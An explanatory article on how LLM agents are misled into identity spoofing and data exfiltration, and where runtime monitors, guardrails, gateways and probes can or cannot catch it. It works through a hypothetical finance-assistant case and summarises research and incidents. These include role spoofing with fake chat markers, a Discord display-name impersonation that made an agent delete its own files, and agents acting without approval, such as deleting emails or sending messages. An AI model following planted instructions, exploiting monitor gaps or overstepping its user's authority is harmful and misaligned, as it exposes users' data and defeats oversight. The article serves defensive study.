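# Identity Spoofing and Data Exfiltration by LLM Agents, and How Runtime Monitors Flag Them

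## What an LLM agent does and what a runtime monitor can see

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is an LLM connected to tools, so its output causes actions such as opening a file, making a payment, or sending a message to a colleague or another agent. People connect these agents to their email, documents and company systems, where the agent usually has the permissions of the person it serves.

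That arrangement invites two kinds of misuse. Identity spoofing means presenting a request or action as coming from a principal when it does not. A principal is a person, organisation or agent on whose authority someone acts. Data exfiltration means moving data to a recipient that the responsible principal has not authorised. Spoofing can lead to exfiltration, because a convincing false identity is an easy way to get data sent to an unauthorised recipient. A runtime monitor is a program, outside the agent's own decision-making, that checks the agent's behaviour while it runs and can flag or block an action.

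### The agent loop and its weak point

An agent works in a loop. The software around the model, called the harness, builds an input from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, a description of each available tool, and the history so far. The model writes a reply. If the reply contains a tool call (the name of a tool with its arguments, such as a mail function with a recipient and a body), the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the history, and sends the updated input back to the model. The loop ends when the model writes a reply without a tool call, which the user receives as the answer. The trace is the ordered record of inputs, messages, calls and results in one run.

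*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides this cycle into eight stages, from the user's prompt to the delivered response. The middle stages (prompting the model, fetching documents or memories, planning a tool call, and running it) can repeat. Text written by strangers can enter at several of these stages. Retrieved documents and tool results join the same stream of text as the user's words, and according to *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), language models have no formal way to distinguish instructions from data.

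Prompt injection exploits this. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user, who types something meant to override the system prompt. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants instructions in a web page, a file or an email, and the agent reads and follows them while doing a legitimate task. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) collects cases from deployed products. In one, an attacker got internal data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot just by sending an email, and the user didn't have to click on anything. In another, a message in a public GitHub issue made an agent publish material from its user's private repositories.

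Security engineers knew about the underlying fault long before language models. In 1988, Norman Hardy described it as the confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing authority that the trickster lacks. His example was a compiler on a timesharing service. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the same directory held the billing records. A user with no access to the billing file named it as the place for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the bills. Nothing checked whether the compiler's permission should apply to a file name the user supplied. An agent that reads mail with its user's permissions is the same kind of deputy, but a stranger can send it a whole plan in ordinary prose rather than just a file name.

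### Dana's assistant, twice

In a hypothetical case, Dana works in the finance office of a small company. Her assistant is an LLM agent that can read her mail, open her files, send email and message a second agent, the records agent. The records agent holds the staff's bank details and releases them when Dana approves. In one run, an attacker gets the bank details. In a similar but harmless run, Dana wants the details sent outside the company.

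| Step | What happens in both runs | Behind it in the attack | Behind it in the harmless twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A request arrives from Dana's verified account | Dana asks for a summary of supplier invoices | Dana asks for the summary, and for the staff bank details to go to the firm's outside accountant |
| 2 | The assistant reads an email from outside the company | Text in the email poses as Dana's instruction to collect the bank details and send them to a certain address | The accountant has sent an invoice and the address for the bank details |
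| 3 | The assistant opens the payroll file | The false instruction calls for it | Dana's request calls for it |
| 4 | The assistant tells the records agent that Dana has approved a request for bank details | False | True |
| 5 | The assistant receives the bank details | The records agent relied on a false approval | The records agent relied on a true one |
| 6 | The assistant emails them to the outside address | The address belongs to the attacker | The address belongs to the accountant |
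| 7 | The assistant reports that the summary is finished | Dana does not know that anything else happened | Dana knows about the transfer, having ordered it |

In both runs, the company's login system has confirmed that step 1 comes from Dana's account. The attack then includes two acts of spoofing. The email's sender poses as Dana to the assistant, and the assistant then passes a false approval to the records agent. The exfiltration is step 6.

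In both imagined worlds, the assistant calls the same tools in the same order with the same arguments. Even the wording of the approval and the address in step 6 are identical, though the address belongs to a different owner in each world. None of the calls is odd in itself, since finance assistants open payroll files and companies send things to their accountants.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) models a monitor that allows or denies each request based on its own state μ, the tool t and the arguments of the call. If the monitor keeps no memory, μ never changes. The two runs present the same t and the same arguments at every call, so the monitor makes the same decision for both. A monitor that records only the sequence of calls cannot separate the runs either, because the sequence is the same in both. To separate them, a monitor needs other information, such as what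 Dana asked for in step 1, where the instruction in step 2 came from, or a company list of the accountant's addresses.

### Where a monitor can sit

Which of that information reaches a monitor depends on where someone installs it.

A guardrail is a filter on the model's input and output. It can receive the full text of Dana's request, the email and the model's reply, so it is well placed to catch an invoice that contains instructions for the agent. LlamaFirewall, one such tool, combines a detector for jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) with a check against the agent's stated goal and a scan of the code the agent writes. A guardrail does not see the outcome of a call, because the model's reply contains only a proposed call, which the harness may or may not carry out.

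A gateway stands between the harness and the servers that run the tools. It receives the tool's name, its arguments and some transport data for every call that passes through it, so at step 6 it would have the recipient's address and the bank details. It would not have Dana's request unless the harness passed that along. Calls that take another route never reach it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists fifteen paths by which an agent's decisions can take effect and works out which of them each monitoring position covers. A plain gateway covers one, the tool call sent over HTTP. A check at the point where the harness dispatches calls covers five and also has the session's context, which can include both Dana's request and the outgoing email. Neither position covers code that opens its own network connection.

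The kernel of the operating system handles nearly every file access and network connection, so a monitor there could in theory cover thirteen of the fifteen paths, but its records wouldn't show what the activity means. A kernel record of step 3, built from system calls (the requests that programs make to the kernel), would contain a file path and a process but not the tool name, the session or any reference to Dana, and it would be mixed in with the activity of unrelated programs. A network filter is even cruder, though it can block direct outbound connections without interpreting them.

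Toyoda and colleagues tested part of this map. They replayed fifteen fixed actions through a real harness, with no language model in the loop, and used a separate kernel sensor to establish what happened instead of trusting each product's own log. A harness check and a gateway together inspected all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions (file writes, new processes, direct connections, access to credentials) took effect unexamined in every run. ActPlane, the only kernel-level product in the test, checked seven of those other eight actions but none of the tool calls, because a kernel monitor checks only the channels where its developers have placed a hook. The fifteen actions cover only four of the map's fifteen paths, so most of the map still rests on reasoning from the designs. "Checked" means only that an action went through a checkpoint; Toyoda and colleagues did not measure whether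 the checkpoint decided correctly.

The last place a monitor can look is inside the model. As a model reads, it computes large arrays of numbers, called hidden states or activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to detect some property from them. Probes for prompt injection score each tool result just after the agent has read it, and Kale and Vishwanath report that Anthropic runs them across many of its products. They add little computation because the model computes the activations anyway. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) notes that a model's written reasoning is not a fully faithful record of its internal computation, so probes may also detect things the reasoning leaves out. But a probe needs access to the hidden states, which suits teams that host an open model themselves. In Dana's case, the probe would score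 the text at step 2, but that score would not show whether she had approved the transfer at step 6.

### Flagging and blocking

A monitor that flags an action raises an alert and lets the run continue, while a monitor that blocks an action stops it before it takes effect. In the formal model of *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, the agent learns only that its blocked call failed.

The probes just described don't block anything. They flag suspicious tool results for a slower second check, often by another language model, so a false alarm only adds one more check. When a monitor wrongly blocks an action, the user loses a piece of work. *StepGuard* (2026), which places a guard model just before the tool runs, therefore measures how many honest tasks are completed as well as how many attacks succeed.

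Timing matters as much as accuracy. A flag raised after step 6 helps with the clean-up but comes too late to protect the bank details. A flag at step 2 comes early enough to prevent the leak, but nothing bad has happened yet and perhaps nothing will, since agents ignore many injections. The same suspicion could reasonably justify an alert at step 2 and a halt at step 6.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes a capability monitor, which keeps a set of tools that the agent may use and removes some of them once the agent has read anything untrusted. If the rule removed Dana's email tool at step 2, it would stop the leak. It would also block the legitimate email in the twin case, where the assistant has also read an outside email and the accountant is waiting. In the paper's model, trusted input can also grant tools, so a fresh confirmation from Dana after step 2 could restore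 the email tool, though asking for it would interrupt her.

### The records that detection needs

A monitor can use only what the system records. In a February 2026 position paper, Zhang and colleagues argue that operators should expect some attacks on LLM applications to succeed, as security teams already do for ordinary computers, and should log enough to detect and reconstruct them. For each of fourteen classes of threat, they list the attacker's entry points and the records that would expose the attack.

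To detect prompt injection, a runtime monitor can use the source, author and freshness of every retrieved document, a fingerprint of its text, and a test of whether a tool result that should contain data has started to contain instructions. To detect leaks of sensitive data, it can rely mainly on a log that links each user and query to the documents retrieved, so that someone can compare the access with the user's rights. It can also scan the agent's answers for personal data. To detect misuse, it can look for tool arguments far outside the usual range, low-privilege identities that trigger high-privilege calls, and high-impact actions with no approval on file.

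Dana's case is a fair test of the list. The list works well at step 2, where the record of sources would show an instruction in Dana's name arriving from outside the company. The list is less useful after that. The assistant works with Dana's permissions, so the access log shows a file that Dana may open, and no low-privilege identity appears anywhere. The approval at step 4 is on file because the assistant wrote it. None of the fourteen classes is specific to identity spoofing. The data leakage class covers leaks through the agent's answers, retrieval beyond the user's rights, and logs and caches. An agent that emails data out with a tool fits none of these well.

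The warning about logs also applies to monitors. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a travel agent that books a flight correctly while its logging system stores the customer's card number in plain text. A monitor that kept a full copy of step 5 would create a second copy of the staff's bank details that someone could steal.

The paper presents an argument, along with a catalogue. Zhang and colleagues did not test how often these records would expose a real attack, and they concede that a legitimate complex instruction can be indistinguishable from a malicious one.

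### AgentDojo

Many researchers run experiments in AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank, each with working tools and a stored state of emails, files or accounts. Each security case pairs a user task, which is an honest request, with an injection task, which is an attacker's goal planted where outside text would naturally appear, such as the body of an email. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 security cases; *SecOPD* (2026) gives 949 pairs for version 1.2.1. After each run, ordinary code checks the final state to see whether the email was sent or the money moved. AgentDojo doesn't use a language model as the judge because the injection might fool that model too.

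AgentDojo's standard attack resembles step 2 of Dana's case. The attacker's message claims to come from the user, gives the user's name, and tells the agent to do the attacker's task first. In 2024 tests on GPT-4o, using the correct name instead of "the user" raised the attack's success rate by only 0.3 percentage points, while using a wrong name cut it from 45.8% to 23.2%.

One defence in the same study has the model pick the tools that the user's request requires before the agent reads anything untrusted, and then restricts the agent to those tools. This filter would probably separate Dana's two runs, because the transfer to the accountant needs outgoing email and a summary of invoices doesn't. It uses information from step 1 that no tool call contains. The filter reduced attack success to 7.5%. It fails when nobody can plan the tools in advance, and in the 17% of cases where the user's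 task needs the same tools as the attack. If Dana had asked the assistant to email the summary to a colleague, the attacker would have had the email tool too.

Good scores on AgentDojo now require careful interpretation. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that fixed attack templates let crude defences look strong. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found cases where the injected text overwrites the bill the agent is supposed to pay, so the user's task cannot succeed whatever the defence does. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that the newer model DeepSeek-v4-Pro resists the standard attack more than 90% of the time with no defence. A filter called PIGuard reduced the standard attack's success rate to zero, but it also cut the share of user tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4%, and freshly generated attacks still succeeded in 8.2% of cases.

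The usual AgentDojo comparison lacks Dana's twin. Its harmless runs are user tasks with the injection left out, as are the "clean twins" that Kale and Vishwanath built from it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) mentions a closer match. AgentDojo can also run an injection task by itself, as though the user had asked for it, so the agent does what the attacker wanted but on a legitimate request. The paper uses such runs to confirm that the agent can do the task, and does not test whether a monitor would avoid flagging them.

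## Posing as the user: displayed identity, verified identity and authority

In step 2 of Dana's case, the assistant reads an email that uses her name and acts as though she wrote it. To explain this error precisely, it helps to distinguish the name on a message, the person who sent it, and what that person is allowed to tell the assistant to do.

A displayed identity is the name, role or label a sender shows, and often anyone can copy it. A verified identity is one confirmed by something the sender cannot simply assert, such as a stable account number or a cryptographic signature. Delegated authority is permission a principal passes to an agent for a stated purpose.

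Displayed identity, verified identity and authority can each exist without the others. An outsider who signs an email "Dana" has only a displayed identity. The firm's accountant, writing from an account the company has checked, has a verified identity but no authority over the payroll file. Authority can also exist when nobody has confirmed an identity. If Dana lost her phone and wrote from a new private address to ask for her invoice summary, she would be entitled to it, though a cautious assistant would still be right to hesitate. If she once told the assistant to produce a report every Monday, it has authority to do so without an incoming message or a displayed name.

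Delegated authority is also narrower than technical permission. The assistant can email the bank details in both of Dana's runs because it works with her permissions, but she authorised it to do so only in the harmless run, and only to one recipient.

A message can involve a false sender, a false role or a false approval. With a false sender, the message comes from someone other than the person it names. With a false role, text that reached the model as tool output is treated as though the user had typed it. With a false approval, the sender is genuine but claims that somebody approved something they did not, as the assistant does to the records agent at step 4. Checking the sender's account exposes a false sender but not a false approval, because in the latter case the account does belong to the person or agent it seems to belong to.

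The email in Dana's case could work in more than one of these ways. The assistant might mistake the text for the next thing she typed, which would be a false role. Or it might recognize the text as an email but assume Dana sent it from another address, which would be a false sender. The resulting tool calls would be the same either way.

### A copied name on Discord

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of a sender posing as someone else. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to break a group of live agents. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine through OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to chat channels, files and a command line. Each had an email account and kept its memory and operating instructions in text files that it could edit. Each also had an owner, who had set it up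 and could change its permissions. Other people ("non-owners" in the paper) could also talk to the agent by email and on the chat service Discord.

The agent in the spoofing case, Ash, ran on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and belonged to a researcher called Chris. A non-owner repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other people. Ash refused and said that such requests should go to Chris. The non-owner then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. The attempt failed because Ash detected that the display name didn't match the account's user ID, which stays the same when the display name changes.

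Next, still under the name Chris, the non-owner opened a new private channel with Ash. The earlier conversation wasn't available there, so Ash had no record of its suspicions. It accepted the impostor as its owner based on the display name and the tone of the messages. It complied with a request to shut down the system and also deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings, character description and records of dealings with people. The impostor then changed the agent's name and reassigned administrative access to it.

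The non-owner's user ID was the same in both channels, but in the private one Ash had nothing to compare it with. Even the check behind Ash's refusal in the first channel was weaker than it looks. Comparing an ID with earlier messages shows that someone has changed their name, but doesn't by itself show which ID belongs to the owner. A stranger using the name "Chris" on a new account might have got through in the first channel too.

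Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's user ID next to his name in the agent's standing instructions, so that the agent can check the same ID in every channel. The agent could then distinguish the attack from a genuine request, in which the real Chris opens a private channel and asks for a shutdown. They describe this as a partial fix, because it depends on the platform supplying a stable ID, and some of the services through which an agent takes requests may not have an equivalent. Their setup also suggests that an agent able to edit its instructions can be persuaded to change the stored ID, so an impostor who got in once could make the change permanent. A check in the harness, where the model cannot change it, would avoid this.

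One success shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it works. Several researchers tried and failed to spoof the owner before one of them found the private-channel route, and Shapira and colleagues did not document every failed attempt, so the number of tries is unknown. The reason the attack worked is also less certain than the fact that it did. Nobody reports a comparison run in which a non-owner opened a private channel under their own name and made the same requests. Agents elsewhere in the study complied with non-owners, so the copied name may have mattered less than the missing history or the privacy of the channel.

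The trick worked again on the same agent. After the two weeks ended, a researcher posed as Chris by the same method and told Ash about an invented emergency involving a named person. Ash emailed the accusation to its whole mailing list and to other recipients, and tried to post it on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Within minutes, participants in the study were asking about the message. The second success makes a fluke less likely, but it is weak evidence about other models.

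In May 2026, attackers took over prominent Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to change the email address on file, according to The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot*. Unlike the confused deputy in section 1, which did not check the user's authority at all, the assistant did carry out a verification step. It sent a confirmation code to the new address, which the attacker had supplied, and then a password reset link. The code therefore confirmed only that the attacker controlled the new mailbox. A code sent to the address already on file would have reached the account's owner. Meta disabled the affected functions the same evening.

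### Tool output taken for the user's message

A false role involves a different mistake, which can happen even if every account is genuine. A language model receives its whole input as one stream of tokens, or word fragments. The harness marks the beginning and end of each message with special tokens and puts a role, such as "user" or "tool", after each opening marker. Text from outside cannot contain a real special token, because the software breaks any imitation into ordinary tokens. A model could therefore identify the source of a passage simply by finding the last real opening marker before it and reading the role that follows.

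Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (October 2026) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that current models do not reliably follow this rule. They planted text in tool results, imitating both the markers of the chat format and the way users write. An attacker has spoofed a role if the model treats the planted text as a message from its user.

A model might ignore a planted request because it recognises that the request was planted, or because it would have refused that request from anyone. Edelman and colleagues therefore ran a control in which the real user asked for the attacker's task as a follow-up to their own request. They used the office-workspace tasks of AgentDojo, the test environment described in section 1, and drew over a hundred random pairs of user and attacker tasks for each model.

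| Model | Did the task when a tool result contained the request | Did the task when the user asked | First rate as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.7% | 28.6% | 103.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.2% | 46.9% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.8% | 49.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.7% | 66.6% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.2% | 65.5% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.0% | 34.8% | 63.1% |

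Claude Opus 5 carried out fewer than a third of the planted tasks, but it carried out no more of them when its real user asked. (The excess over 100% is within the margin of error.) The low rate in the attack column is therefore mostly due to the nature of the tasks, some of which are blatantly malicious, and very little of it is due to an ability to tell who was asking.

The second testbed removes that protection. Edelman and colleagues set up five kinds of everyday work (bank accounts, documents, calendars, email and climate control) and drew the user's task and the attacker's task from the same pool. In a typical task, the agent reads something with one tool and acts on it with another, for instance by forwarding an email from a particular sender. Without an attack, every model made the correct tool call more than 95% of the time. Under attack, the attacker's task succeeded more than 95%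 of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5%.

The second result matters more for Dana because sending staff bank details to an accountant is a reasonable task for a finance assistant when its user asks. A model that relies on refusing tasks that look bad therefore has no reason to refuse. Edelman and colleagues' control also resembles the harmless version of her case, since the same task comes from the person entitled to order it.

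Both testbeds give the attacker more freedom than many real tools would. The attacker could insert any characters into a tool result, and the harness did not escape them (rewrite characters such as line breaks and quotation marks so that they can't pass for formatting). AgentDojo normally does some escaping, so these figures aren't comparable with its usual scores. Edelman and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that a model should be able to rely on the real special tokens whatever the surrounding text looks like. That is a fair defence for a test of what models can do, but the stricter tests are a better guide to how exposed a given product is.

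They ran those on two models. With AgentDojo's default format, the attack still worked on GPT-5.4, at 86.6% of the control rate, but not on Claude Opus 5. With tool results in JSON, another common format, and with line breaks and quotation marks escaped, it worked on both, at 82.6% and 83.6% of control. So escaping helps somewhat, and it helped a great deal on one model in one format, but it doesn't seem safe to rely on.

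A model may ignore a rule this simple because style, marker-like structure and real markers all point to the same answer during ordinary training, so it can learn to rely on any mixture of them. Edelman and colleagues asked models whether a snippet in a conversation had come from a tool. Some conversations had a misleading style but no imitation markers, while others had imitation markers around random web text. Misleading style rarely fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but imitation markers did. GPT-5.4 was more often wrong when the style was misleading.

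Edelman and colleagues construct a two-layer network with a parameter η, between 0 and 1, that sets how far an imitation marker counts as a real one. When the network relies on markers, it identifies the true role even under attack if η is 0, but takes the role that follows the latest marker, real or fake, if η is 1. Every value of η produces the same output on a conversation with no fake markers, so training on such conversations doesn't favor the safe value, even if they include attacks that rely on style alone. The construction doesn't prove that large models work this way, but an experiment on the open model Qwen3.5-27B fits it. Misleading style and imitation markers each fooled that model completely. Fine-tuning it against misleading style gave little protection against imitation markers, and none against those in Qwen's own format. Fine-tuning against imitation markers gave no protection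 against misleading style.

Edelman and colleagues propose a defence that relies on the harness always having a record of each message's true role. A linear probe, the simple classifier on hidden states introduced in section 1, estimates for each token whether the model is treating it as tool output. If part of a tool result registers as the user's words, the monitor flags it. Oddly, the probes worked best when trained on conversations made of random tokens, with no attacks among them. On attacks held back for testing, these probes separated clean from spoofed conversations almost perfectly, and at false-alarm rates of up to 1% they did better than probes trained on real injections. The comparison counted only injections that had succeeded at least once in eight runs, which seems reasonable for a monitor meant to detect when a model has been fooled.

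Another way to detect spoofing is to ask the model itself who sent each passage. This also worked well, but it adds a lot of computation, and it failed when the planted text included an instruction about how to answer. In that case, the open model Gemma 4 31B attributed almost every injection to the tool, as the attacker wanted, and the check detected almost none of them.

The probe detects only role spoofing. If the email in Dana's case persuades the assistant that she is writing from another address, it may correctly classify the text as tool output and still obey it. The probe would probably not have helped Ash either. Chat messages normally reach a model in the user role, whoever typed them, so the role would have been correct even though the message came from the wrong person.

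### A claim that someone in charge has approved

False approvals have had less careful study. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for multi-agent systems, includes a similar attack. Its impersonation attack adds a phrase to the user's query that attributes the request to an administrator or another authority. The query still arrives as the user's own, so the account and role are correct and only the attribution is false.

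The benchmark has fifty impersonation cases, ten in each of five fields: education, law, finance, healthcare and news. Each system consists of four agents with different jobs. In Swarm, a configuration in which the agents decide among themselves who acts next, the attack succeeded in 82% of cases on average across ten models, ranging from 52% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 94% for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-32B. The benchmark measured success using a separate language model as a judge and a check of which tools the agents had called.

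Kavathekar and colleagues attribute the high rate to agents giving priority to instructions from apparent authorities, but the agents may simply have followed most instructions, whoever gave them. The benchmark also includes direct injections, which add a malicious instruction to the query without invoking anyone's authority. In Swarm, these succeeded less often than impersonation, at about 68% on average. Under a central orchestrator, where one lead agent assigns the work, they succeeded slightly more often, at 81% against 78% for impersonation. The two sets of attacks differ in other ways as well, since the direct injections came with special attack tools. Isolating the effect of a claimed approval would require running each request with no claim, a false claim and a true claim, and TAMAS reports no such comparison.

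The models are also old (GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 among them) and the tools were synthetic, so the 82% shouldn't be read as an estimate for agents in use in late 2026. The form of the attack is still relevant, though. Neither a user ID nor a role probe would flag it, because the sender and the role are both what they appear to be. A monitor would need a record of the approval from a source other than the person or agent claiming it, and step 4 of Dana's case has no such record.

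### A login code in the mailbox

The definitions are harder to apply when an agent acts inside its own user's account. Suppose a supplier's statement requires a login, and the supplier's website emails Dana a one-time code. Her assistant reads the code in her mailbox and uses it to log in as Dana without asking her.

The website's check has passed. A one-time code counts as verification because a stranger cannot produce it just by claiming to be Dana, but it shows only that whoever typed it can read Dana's mail. That used to be decent evidence that Dana had typed it. Once she has given an assistant access to her mailbox, the code no longer distinguishes between the two of them.

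Whether the login is spoofing depends on what Dana asked for. If she told the assistant to fetch the statement from that website, the login comes from her, much as a letter does when a secretary signs it on instruction. The assistant has neither spoofed her nor exceeded its authority, though she might have liked to be asked first. If she asked only for a summary of her mail, and the assistant logged in to fill a gap in the summary, it has exceeded its authority. It has also spoofed her in the sense defined in section 1, because the website treated the login as hers when she had not asked for it.

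On this reading, nearly every overreach in a user's account counts as a spoof, at least when an outsider takes the act for the user's own. According to the AI Incident Database, the investor Katie Jacobs Stanton reported in August 2026 that Instinct, a personal AI assistant, had sent a harmless email from her account without checking with her. The recipient had good reason to think Stanton had sent it. But for somebody building a monitor, "excess of authority" is the more useful description of such cases. Both the account and the assistant are the user's, so an identity check will find nothing wrong, and the monitor has to compare the act with what the user permitted.

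Users can be wrong about what they have authorized. Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* describes how YouTuber Matt Robb complained that Meta's agent Muse had given out his home address without permission while selling his things online. He had in fact chosen "allow always" rather than "allow one time" when the agent first drafted the message. A monitor that checked the permission record would have let the message through and, going by that record, would have been right to. If Dana had once ticked a similar box for logins, the assistant in the code case would have had her authority, whether or not she remembered giving it.

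Approval rules sometimes miss actions they should cover. In the newspaper Mint's *Personal AI agents are great*, an Instinct user says the assistant sends her an approval link for anything she buys with a credit card, but it bought her a bikini she had not approved. She thinks it could skip the link because the payment came from store credit. If she is right, the safeguard covered only credit card payments. Similarly, a rule that the assistant must ask before using Dana's password would not cover the login code, which the assistant can read for itself.

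An agent can also lose an instruction that limits its authority during a run. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, told an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval before acting. Her inbox was so large that the software compressed the agent's history to make room, and the compression removed her instruction. The agent then deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. This was not spoofing, since Yue was the real owner and wrote from her own account. But the weakness resembles the one in Ash's private channel. In both cases, the fact that should have stopped the agent was stored only in a conversation history that the agent no longer had.

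Outside parties know even less. US banks have started to detect AI agents in customers' accounts but often cannot tell whether the customer asked for the activity, according to Axios reporting relayed in UA.News' *1Password launches platform for AI agents to log in without password access*. The password manager in that article, 1Password for Agents, addresses part of the problem by having the agent identify itself with its own digital key. The user then approves or rejects the login attempt, and 1Password fills in the password without showing it to the agent. This separates the assistant's identity from Dana's and gets her approval for that specific login.

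It would not necessarily close the route through her mailbox. In Tom's Guide's *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access*, Rishi Bhargava, co-founder of Descope, which sells identity security products, warns that an agent with access to someone's email could reset the passwords of their other accounts. He has a commercial interest in the warning, but the mechanism is clear. An assistant that can request a reset and read the resulting email does not need to ask 1Password for the stored password.

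## Posing as another agent or as a person

At step 4 of Dana's case, the records agent receives a message in which her assistant claims that she has approved the release of the staff's bank details. The records agent can't see Dana's mailbox or her conversation with the assistant. A human clerk who had doubts could phone her, but the records agent has only the message and whatever it knows about the sender.

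### How one agent recognises another

The simplest systems rely on role descriptions. A developer writes in the records agent's system prompt that it works with a finance assistant, which may request bank details on Dana's behalf. The records agent then receives messages under the finance assistant's name. It can use the description to determine what the finance assistant may request, but not whether the assistant actually sent a given message.

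Developers can't write such descriptions for agents they have never heard of, so some systems let each agent publish its own. In Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google introduced in 2025, an agent publishes a card with its name, web address and skills, and other agents read the card to decide whether to give it work. But an agent whose card offers payroll auditing may be bad at auditing, or may exist to collect payroll files. Skill files, which an agent loads to learn how to do a kind of task, raise a similar problem. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) tests eleven open-source agents for misplaced trust in these files.

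Messages also carry metadata, such as a sender field, a timestamp and a conversation ID. Its reliability depends on who fills it in. The sender field is a verified identity if a server fills it in after checking a login, but only a displayed identity if the sending agent writes it.

Logging in requires a credential, a secret such as a password or cryptographic key. A valid credential shows only that the sender holds the secret. If five agents share one key, the recipient knows only that a message came from one of the five or from someone who stole the key. In Entra Agent ID, Microsoft's system for managing the identities of AI agents in companies, many agents can depend on one template, called a blueprint. Datadog Security Labs warns that an attacker who can add a credential to a blueprint can gain access to every agent identity based on it, including those in other organisations. It demonstrated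 such an attack and singled out agents from outside suppliers as a risk, because one supplier's blueprint can create many agents with different permissions.

### Three ways to mislead the records agent

An attacker can add a false agent to the workflow. Suppose Dana's company lets agents find each other through a directory, and the attacker registers a "payroll verification agent" there. When the assistant looks for help with the payroll file, it finds a listing that matches the task and hands the file over. The false agent could also take a name close to the assistant's and ask the records agent for the bank details. The attacker doesn't need to take over a legitimate agent or tamper with anyone's messages. A monitor with a list of approved agents could flag the false agent on first contact, but it would also flag every legitimate new agent until somebody updated the list.

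In an agent-in-the-middle attack, both agents are honest and the attacker alters what passes between them. The attacker might control a message queue, a shared file, or a coordinating agent that relays requests. Suppose the assistant asks the records agent how many employees have bank details on file. The attacker changes this into a request for the details themselves and adds that Dana has approved it. When the reply comes, the attacker keeps the details and passes on only the number. The exchange looks normal to both agents, because the assistant receives the number it asked for and the records agent receives what looks like a routine request from a known colleague.

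Encrypting each link doesn't help if the attacker controls a relay, since relays decrypt the messages they pass on. If the assistant signs the whole message, the records agent can detect the change by checking the signature, provided the attacker doesn't have the assistant's key. But a coordinating agent often has good reason to rewrite messages, for instance to summarise them or split a task in two, and any rewriting breaks the signature. The system then has to forward the signed original as well, or trust the coordinator. A monitor that sees both ends could compare the message sent with the message received, but it would have to judge whether a change in wording also changed the meaning.

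Step 4 needs only a false approval from the genuine assistant, not a false agent or an altered message. If the assistant mistook the attacker's email for an instruction from Dana, it is passing on what it read rather than lying, and a monitor that looks for signs of deceit in its reasoning might find none.

### What authentication leaves open

Authentication checks which account, key or machine a message came from, so it would expose an impostor who used the assistant's name without its credential. It cannot verify whether the sender's statements are true, as the false approval at step 4 shows.

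TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* describes an AI agent, found by the security company Socket, that built up a record of accepted contributions to open-source software and then emailed maintainers to sell consulting services. The agent did not disclose that it was an AI on GitHub, where it contributed, or on its commercial website. Its emails passed SPF and DKIM, two standard checks that confirm which internet domain a message came from. The checks worked properly, since they are not designed to detect whether the sender is a person.

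Claims about ability need separate evidence, such as a test or a record of past work, while claims of approval need confirmation from the person who approved. Dana, for example, could sign an approval that names the data, the recipient and an expiry date, which the records agent could check without trusting the assistant. This works only if the assistant can't produce the signature itself, as it could if signing required only a code sent to Dana's mailbox.

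### The source of the 82.4% figure

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) gave 17 language models a tool for running commands on a computer and tried to make each one install malware that hands control of the machine to an attacker. Fourteen models (82.4%) ran the malware when another agent asked them to, compared with seven (41.2%) under direct prompt injection. These figures, from July 2025, suggest that agents trust each other far too much.

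In the direct test, the agent received the text of an infected PDF and was asked to check it for anything malicious and run the command if it seemed safe. In another test, an ordinary user asked a question, and the agent looked up the answer in a document that contained an urgent order to run the command, hidden in tiny white letters on a white background. Nine models (52.9%) obeyed. The peer test used the same poisoned document, but the agent that read it then called a second agent with command-line access.

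The calling agent in the peer test was genuine, but the document had misled it, much as the email misleads Dana's assistant before step 4. The 82.4% figure therefore applies to harmful requests relayed by a real peer agent and doesn't show how often an agent would accept an impostor.

Of the ten models that refused in the direct test, eight, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Opus, ran the malware when another agent requested it. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash ran it in the direct test but refused another agent. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models apply looser rules to other agents than to people. They argue that trust between the agents was the only relevant difference, since the agents were otherwise built alike.

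That claim is too strong. The model was told to look for malice in the direct test but, as far as the description shows, not in the peer test. The system prompts also differed, and the second agent's prompt included a statement that other agents call on it "to complete specific operations". The calling agent may also have passed on the command without the strange message around it, which would have removed a warning sign. To isolate the effect of trust, an experimenter would send the same text to the same agent under the same instructions, and change only whether the text came from a user or a peer.

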